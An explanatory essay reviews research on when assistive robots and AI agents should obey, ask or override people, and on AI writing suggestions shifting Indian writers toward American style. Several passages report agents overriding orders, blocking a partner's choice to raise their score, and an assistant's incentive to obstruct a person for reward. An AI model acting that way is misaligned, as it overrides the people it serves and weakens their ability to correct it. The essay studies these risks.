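
The owner of the red mug could order the robot to keep the knife away from it, and a robot that always obeyed would never have to work out why. But people sometimes give orders by mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot would serve a person better by disobeying her.

### Obeying orders or acting on preferences

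In the model, a person and a robot play many rounds, each with a new set of possible actions. The person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They share a reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only she knows the weights. She is noisily rational, so her orders are usually good and the robot can learn the weights from them.

Suppose she orders tomato soup nine times in ten and onion soup once. If she is merely noisy, the onion order was probably a slip, and the robot would serve her better by making tomato soup. A robot that always obeys repeats all her slips. Milli and colleagues call the difference the autonomy advantage:

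$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(o)\big]$$

Here $o$ is her order, $a$ is what the robot does, and $R$ is the reward they share. A robot that makes the best use of her past orders provably never has a negative expected advantage, as long as its model of her is right. It can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. Such a robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake.

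The simulation used ten actions and ten features per round. The paper's $\beta$ measures noise, so its setting of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here. The robot estimated the weights that made the person's orders most likely. It earned more than an obedient robot, and its advantage eventually came close to the largest possible. It also obeyed less and less, until it followed an order only when that order was the best available. People who made more mistakes gained more in the end, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

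These benefits depend on whether the robot's model includes the features that matter to her. When the simulated robot's model lacked some of them, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Freedman and colleagues gave similar advice about lists of options, though Bobu and colleagues warned that a longer list of goals makes an accidental fit more likely.

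The kitchen example shows why a missing feature is so harmful. Suppose the robot's only feature is points, with 0 for doing nothing, 20 for onion soup and 40 for tomato soup. The robot makes tomato soup if it thinks she wants points, and does nothing if it thinks she wants to lose them. Onion soup is never the single best choice, whatever weight the robot gives to points, so it may never make onion soup, however often she orders it.

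### Checking for a missing feature

Milli and colleagues use this stubbornness as a warning sign. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and computes after each one whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about her. A robot with the right features nearly always would have, because it can usually find weights that make the order the best choice. With ten features and ten actions, as in the simulation, such weights exist for practically any order, but with one feature and the same ten actions, they exist only for the actions with the most and the least of that feature.

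A robot can obey every order for a trial period and track how many it would have refused. If that is more than a small share, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. Otherwise it can start using its own judgement. In simulation, a robot that ran this check over ten orders did better than one without it when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

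This safeguard is sensible and takes little effort, but like the robot arm's test for a missing goal, it fails if a known feature happens to explain her orders.

The model also assumes that all mistakes are random noise. Someone who wrongly believes that onion soup earns double will order it consistently, and a robot with a feature for onions will learn to make it for her. Milli and colleagues show that their robot behaves the same whether or not it correctly estimates how noisy a person's choices are, because an error there only rescales its estimated weights. This doesn't help if her mistakes aren't noise, and they acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational.

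### What a question is worth

A kitchen agent that could talk would also be able to ask. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. Steering the partner to tomatoes gains 10 if she is making an error, but loses 30 if she has another goal. Asking costs 1, and she answers truthfully, so the agent then steers her only if she wants it to. Leaving her alone is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that she has another goal, the expected values are

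$$\text{steer} = 10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$$

$$\text{ask} = 10(1-p) - 1 = 9 - 10p$$

| Probability of another goal | Steer | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 0.494 | −9.8 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −28.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Asking is the best choice when $p$ is between about 0.03 and 0.9. The third row uses the agent's probability of a side goal after the ten soups, about 49%. At that probability, steering would be a serious mistake, and leaving her alone would miss a worthwhile chance to help.

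An agent that had omitted side goals from its list would use $p = 0$ for the same partner. It would value steering at 10 and asking at 9, so it would steer without asking. Making the penalty for asking small can't fix this, because the agent sees nothing to ask about.

The wording of the question matters too. If the agent asks "Do you want to make onion soup?", both the misinformed cook and the onion lover will say yes. The agent would do better to tell the cook about the bonus first, then ask whether she would still rather make onion soup.

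### When asking is less useful

People don't always answer accurately. Suppose each kind of partner gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. At $p = 0.494$, asking and then acting on the answer is worth only about 0.1, so the agent might as well leave the partner alone. Wrong answers from onion lovers do more harm than wrong answers from misinformed cooks. If only onion lovers misreport, perhaps by agreeing to tomatoes out of politeness, asking is worth 1.1. If only misinformed cooks do, it is worth 3.0, because the agent just misses a chance to help them. An agent should therefore be more careful about acting on a hesitant yes to steering than on a hesitant no.

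Questions can also interrupt the partner. If she is in the middle of a rush and the penalty for asking is 6 instead of 1, the value of asking falls to about −0.9 and the agent should leave her alone. But if her answer would settle ten similar decisions, the total value is about 45 even with the higher penalty, so the agent should ask once and remember the answer.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, built a household robot around this idea. It decides before each task whether to ask what the person intends or needs, and it stores the answers for later days. They score it by

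$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, and one that asks at every other step has to be right 90% of the time to match it. In simulated homes, robots that could ask were more accurate than robots that couldn't, and scored better on this measure. However, the measure counts every wrong action equally, so taking onions away from someone who wants them would count the same as failing to help someone who had missed the bonus.

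When a mistake would be dangerous, it can be better to act before asking. Suppose the partner is about to start a fire, so her error would mean a loss of 200, and all the other numbers stay the same. A truthful answer that comes in time is still better than steering at $p = 0.494$. But if there is a 20% chance that the fire starts before she answers, asking is worth about 80 and steering about 86. The agent should then stop her first and ask afterwards. It should also choose the mildest action that prevents the fire, since she may know something it doesn't.

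Finally, the agent may be able to act and let her correct it. If she can say "stop" at once, the loss from wrongly steering her might be only 2 instead of 30. Steering is then worth $10 - 12p$, or 4.1 at $p = 0.494$, the same as asking. But this holds only if she feels able to object. Hong and colleagues' agent could block a partner who kept heading for the onions, which would make correcting it much harder.

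### Assistants that clarify requests

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of calculation to requests in ordinary language. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering it.

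Many other assistants choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that the answer may not change what the assistant should do. For example, learning why someone likes onion soup could greatly reduce the assistant's uncertainty about her without changing which soup it should help her make.

In a household planning test, the new assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while an assistant trained specifically to clarify requests satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked. In a question-answering test where users could correct a wrong answer, it often correctly judged that asking first would bring no extra benefit. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at judging this, and they asked for clarification less often as the researchers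 let them reason more.

These results are encouraging, but the users were language models whose goals the researchers had set. Real users may be unsure what they want. The assistant can consider only goals that its language model generates, although it can add new ones as the conversation continues.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants whose assistant was trained to ask clarifying questions answered fewer questions but wrote longer replies, and got better results. This suggests that the number of questions is a poor measure of how much work they demand, and that people will put in more effort when the questions are useful.

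An assistant can ask a good question and still miss an important constraint. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an online experiment on everyday decisions in which the assistant either asked questions before responding or did not. Some of the assistant's responses respected the preference a question had revealed but broke another constraint on the same part of the decision. For instance, an assistant might ask which cuisine someone likes, then recommend a restaurant that serves it but that they can't afford.

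All four studies concern unclear requests or needs. An agent that interrupts someone to ask about an apparent mistake has a harder job, because the person may not have asked for help and may take the question as criticism.

### Assistance games

The onion calculation is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. If $\theta$ stands for her goal, they both receive the reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ when she takes action $a_H$ and the assistant takes action $a_R$ in situation $s$. The assistant begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates the probabilities as it watches her.

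An Overcooked agent with a fixed task reward is rewarded for the task whatever its partner wants. In an assistance game, steering the partner toward the wrong goal lowers the assistant's own reward, so while the assistant is unsure what she wants, it has a reason to find out more or hold back.

Earlier research had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in Minecraft, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, while the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

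The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then searches through sequences of actions and averages their rewards over the predicted goals. If it predicts a 70% chance that a block belongs on top of a wall, placing it has an expected immediate reward of $0.7 - 0.3$, or 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, which favors waiting.

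To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, then made the simulated person by combining some planning with a model that imitated those people. Simulated people that only maximised the reward built much faster than real people and were poor predictors of what real people did.

An earlier attempt with a standard reinforcement learning method had barely helped. To make learning easier, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions, but they warn that this could be dangerous. Such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing a block and placing it itself, so it would have an incentive to get in her way even if it had identified her goal correctly.

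In simulation, the final assistant built about 26% of the house, so the simulated person had to place or break 179 blocks instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

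The assistant had not seen the test houses during training, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. The researchers assigned each participant a house and showed its plan on the screen. The study therefore tested new goals, but only ones within the range the assistant had learned to expect.

Each of the $10^{400}$ goals in this game is an arrangement of blocks, so none can represent a person's wish to build the roof herself. If the assistant finishes it for her, the score will rise, but she will have lost the part she was looking forward to. The opposite problem could arise if a participant broke a correct block by accident, because the assistant might treat her slip as a correction. How often it does so depends on how closely the simulated person's slips matched real ones.

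### When the robot may be wrong too

In the examples so far, the agent knew the facts even when it was unsure of the goal. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which both partners make mistakes. A person guides a robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. Each sometimes mistakes a safe square for a slippery one or the reverse, and fog hides part of the lake from the person. The robot can carry out the person's move, interrupt it, or take control and make a different one. The person can then accept the robot's decision or resist it.

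The first study analysed data from 29 people who played with five versions of the robot. One version never intervened. The other four either interrupted or took control, with or without an explanation, and all used the same rule to decide when to intervene. Every form of intervention improved the score. Taking control produced the highest scores, but most people least wanted to work with the version that took control without explaining. Most preferred the version that interrupted and explained, even though its explanations did not significantly improve the score.

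The rule had a good safeguard in that the robot gave way if a person kept choosing the move it was trying to prevent. A person who persists may have seen something the robot missed or may care about something else, and the robot can let her continue without determining which.

For a second study, the researchers built a robot that learns how willing each person is to comply. It starts with a range of possible compliance rates, updates them each time the person accepts or resists, and then chooses the intervention with the best expected score. Among the 25 people whose data they analysed, this robot scored higher than the fixed rule, and 68% preferred it to the alternatives. One alternative deliberately worked against the player, so the comparison with the fixed rule is more informative, and people significantly preferred the adaptive robot there too.

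Natarajan and colleagues assume that the person and the robot both know the reward. This was reasonable because they had told the players to take the shortest path. But under this assumption, the robot learns from a refusal only how likely the person is to comply next time. Like Dieckow and Murena's assistant, it would count a detour the person enjoys as a loss.

Asking a partner about her goal won't correct the robot's own mistakes. If she says she wants the shortest route, a robot that has mistaken a safe square for a slippery one will still steer her away from it, so it also needs to ask what she can see.

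### Leaving her the final choice

An assistant can influence a person's decision by choosing which options she sees, while leaving the final choice to her. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can help her even when the assistant ranks the options differently than she does.

In their example, a driver prefers the first of three routes, then the second, then the third, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. Alone, she picks her favourite route 90% of the time. A map service that shows her only the first and third routes raises this to 100%, because she never confuses those two. The service has ranked the third route above the second, against her own preference, but in doing so it has removed the option most likely to mislead her.

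Song and colleagues prove that when only the best option has any value to the person, the most helpful algorithm ranks it first and reverses the order of the others. Her favourite then tends to appear beside options she can easily reject. Moving her favourite down always hurts her, because she may not see it.

Different preferences can also do harm when the options left out are nearly as good as her favourite or when she makes many mistakes. Suppose the three routes are worth 100, 90 and 0 to her. The careful driver gets 99 on average when choosing from all three, and 100 from a shorter list of the first and third. A driver who chooses at random gets about 63 on average from all three but only 50 from the shorter list. She would get 95 from a list of the first and second.

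The benefit also depends on whether she really is making a mistake when she chooses the second route. If she takes it one day in ten because it follows the coast and she has time to spare, the service has removed the route she wanted on those days, even though she still makes the final choice. Showing all three routes and marking the fastest would be only slightly worse for the hurried driver and would keep the coast road available.

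Using one list for many people creates further conflicts. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the list with the highest average benefit may leave the minority worse off than choosing without help. Song and colleagues find that a little randomness can sometimes prevent this. When an unusual option appears occasionally, the few who love it can take it, and most others will ignore it.

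Song and colleagues also tested their ideas on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, using menus that offered three of five kinds. They simulated how accurately people chose, and past a certain level of accuracy, fewer people benefited from a shorter menu. They couldn't tell from the data whether an unusual ranking reflected someone's taste or a mistake in reporting it. They assumed every ranking was correct and added simulated mistakes.

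## Writing suggestions that moved Indian writers toward American style

Unlike the driver in Song and colleagues' example, who could pick only from the routes the map service showed her, someone writing with autocomplete can ignore every suggestion. Yet in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found that suggestions from a language model made Indian participants write more like Americans.

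The participants were 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions were randomly assigned to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, and the others wrote without them.

Whenever a writer who was given suggestions paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed up to ten words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to ignore them. Writers ignored about seven in eight of the 12,015 suggestions, usually within half a second. But they accepted about six per text, and these made up about half of the final wording.

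### How much more alike the texts became

To compare the texts, the researchers used another OpenAI model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and wording. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

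Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that with some embedding models, this kind of similarity measure rises just because texts get longer. Length is unlikely to explain the result here, because the texts in all four groups were of similar length. Liu and Shu also reviewed five studies that, like this one, used a commercial provider's embeddings and did not compare different periods, and they rated none of them at risk.

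Suggestions also made texts more alike within each country, so the researchers checked which group had moved further toward the other. Both shifts were small, but the Indian writers' was larger. With suggestions, Indian texts were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American texts, and American texts were 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian ones.

The researchers also trained a simple program to predict a writer's country from a text's embedding. For the leave emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, when guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the change, since suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

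The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. The similarity test, for example, treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations, although they came from 118 people. Still, the different measures show an effect in the same direction.

### The work of correcting suggestions

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indian writers had to put in more effort for similar benefits. Their figures support this only weakly.

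| Average per text | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts with at least one accepted suggestion changed or deleted | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

(The acceptance rates are higher than one in eight because they are averages over texts, and writers who saw fewer suggestions tended to accept a larger share.)

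The third row is the main evidence about correcting suggestions. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same texts, as if each resample were new data. An ordinary comparison of the 144 Indian and 116 American texts gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of about 12. The measure also counts a text with one changed word the same as a text with ten rewritten phrases, so it doesn't show much about how much work the corrections took.

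The two groups did not differ significantly in time saved. The claim that Americans gained more comes from dividing each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions she accepted. This ratio falls as a person accepts more suggestions, even if each one helps her equally. Suppose two people write 0.30 words per second alone, and each accepted suggestion adds 0.02. The one who accepts two suggestions reaches 0.34, or 0.17 per suggestion, while the one who accepts six reaches 0.42, or 0.07 per suggestion.

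### Why the commoner phrase tends to win

A language model estimates how likely each continuation of a text is, and autocomplete shows one of the likelier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "My favourite food is" the model gives pizza a probability of 30%, burgers 3% and biryani 1%. The writer first sees "pizza", which she can accept with one key. If she wants biryani, she has to type "b", which brings up "burgers", and then "i" before "biryani" appears.

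The real suggestions followed this pattern. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure was almost always Western and never the one the Indian participant ended up writing about.

A tool that ranks continuations by how common they are can't distinguish an unusual choice from a mistake, since both look unlikely. The researchers had a simpler version of this problem when they checked the texts for grammatical errors. The checker's spelling rules flagged Indian names as mistakes, so the researchers had to turn those rules off.

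Once the tool has suggested biryani, it starts proposing ways to describe the dish, and typing a different description takes more work than typing two letters. Suppose the writer's own description, with the regional recipe and the right pickle, is worth 5 to her, and a stock phrase about rich flavours is worth 4. If the effort of typing her own subtracts 2, she gets 3 by typing it and 4 by pressing Tab to accept the stock phrase. In a letter to her sister, her own description might be worth 8, so she would type it.

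Her choice of the stock phrase therefore shows only that her own wording wasn't worth the extra effort. A developer would be wrong to conclude that she liked the phrase better. The experiment probably made effort matter more than usual, because participants received a flat \$2, had to write at least 50 words per text and never sent the email to a real boss.

The tool could shift a writer's style without steering her, because the easiest words to use were the most common ones. Hong and colleagues' agent learned to block the onions because doing so raised its score. GPT-4o, by contrast, had no score in this experiment that depended on what the writer did, and she could refuse each suggestion by continuing to type. If a company trained its tool to get more suggestions accepted, the tool would be closer to a steering agent, with acceptance as its task reward.

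### Whether the writers wanted the new wording

Agarwal and colleagues open their paper with a cartoon of a writer who means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan but settles for Sylvester Stallone. Two Indian participants who had suggestions wrote about Stallone, and none without them did. But about the same share of each group chose Khan, 5 of 36 with suggestions and 3 of 24 without.

Other choices of subject also changed little. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. Five of those with suggestions chose Christmas, compared with three of those without. Those with suggestions chose Indian public figures somewhat less often (44% compared with 54%), but with so few people, this could easily be chance.

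Most writers seem to have kept the subject they wanted but accepted suggested wording. One participant, writing without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but filled much of her text with family gatherings, gifts and happiness. The researchers picked these examples, and they come from different people, so they can't show what the second writer would have written alone. She may have planned to mention the goddess, or she may have had no particular phrase in mind until one appeared on the screen. The word "overridden" fits the first possibility much better than the second.

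Some writers may also have preferred the result. Indian texts written with suggestions had a more varied vocabulary, similar to that of American texts, which a writer could reasonably see as an improvement. The study doesn't report asking people whether they approved of their final wording, so it can show that suggestions changed how the Indian group wrote on average, but not how many would have objected. A fairer test of what they wanted would show each writer her own phrase and the suggested one side by side, so that choosing either took one key press.

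Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They adapted the experiment for 149 new Indian and American participants, all of whom had suggestions. Before writing, some saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. On average, people who saw the chart took a 20% smaller share of their text from suggestions.

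The chart's effect suggests that not everyone was fully content with the suggested wording. But the chart may instead have made people suspicious of suggestions they would otherwise have liked, since most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values it showed. Indian participants again relied on suggestions more than Americans did. Everyone wrote with suggestions, so the study could not retest whether suggestions make the two groups write more alike.

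### Whole drafts instead of phrases

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) compared each person's writing with and without AI assistance. In this preregistered experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

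The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of these than Americans when writing alone. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, while the apologetic draft raised it by only 0.23. The apologetic draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90, and the direct one lowered it by 0.53. Drafts therefore don't always shift writing toward American style.

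Sakai and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as a sign that mismatched drafts have more influence. A simpler explanation is that the final emails took on the style of the drafts, which supplied at least 85% of each email on average, so people whose own style was furthest from the draft's moved furthest. One of the researchers' estimates fits this explanation. For every extra marker in a person's unassisted email, the change in their marker count was 0.93 lower, so very little of the difference between writers remained once they had a draft. That estimate may exaggerate how much the differences shrank, though, because a single email about a different situation is only a rough guide to someone's style.

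Japanese participants kept 87% of the direct draft and 90% of the apologetic one, so they may have noticed that the direct one didn't suit them. The researchers say they can't tell whether people missed the mismatch or saw it and accepted it. The results also leave out everyone who didn't generate both drafts, including 36% of the eligible Americans, so the people most likely to object were missing from the comparison. One American who used neither draft explained that writing it herself felt "more genuine".

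### When the writer's aim is known

An experiment can separate a shift people want from one they don't if it starts with a known aim. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited text from a language model to match their personal style. Their edits brought the text closer to their unassisted writing, but it still resembled the model's writing more than their own. The remaining difference was therefore a shortfall from their aim. However, the researchers set that aim, and someone writing an ordinary email may care less about matching their own style.

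People can also notice that the words aren't quite theirs. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a language model however they liked. Those who used it heavily were significantly more likely to say the essay was not in their voice, and their essays were more often neutral on the question. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

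The clearest examples of language models undoing writers' choices come from edits to finished texts. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using comments that a human expert had written for each student. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly changed the meaning. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. The grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The students' own revisions changed their essays less, and in more varied directions.

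In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three newer models revised 300 personal stories, sometimes with an instruction to preserve the author's voice. The instruction made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. Neither of these tests let the original writers reject edits, so they show how the models change a text but not which changes a writer would accept.

### Learning from what a writer rejects

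None of these experiments tested an assistant that learns which choices a particular writer wants to keep. In the autocomplete study, GPT-4o's instructions included the essay topic but nothing about the writer or the suggestions she had already rejected. Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking writers for samples of their work or a personal profile at the start, which would interrupt them far less than asking about every phrase.

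The tool could also learn from refusals, as De Peuter and Kaski's assistant did, but most refusals would be weak evidence. A writer who types past a suggestion within half a second may not have read it. Rewriting an accepted phrase is stronger evidence, because the writer has at least seen what she is changing.
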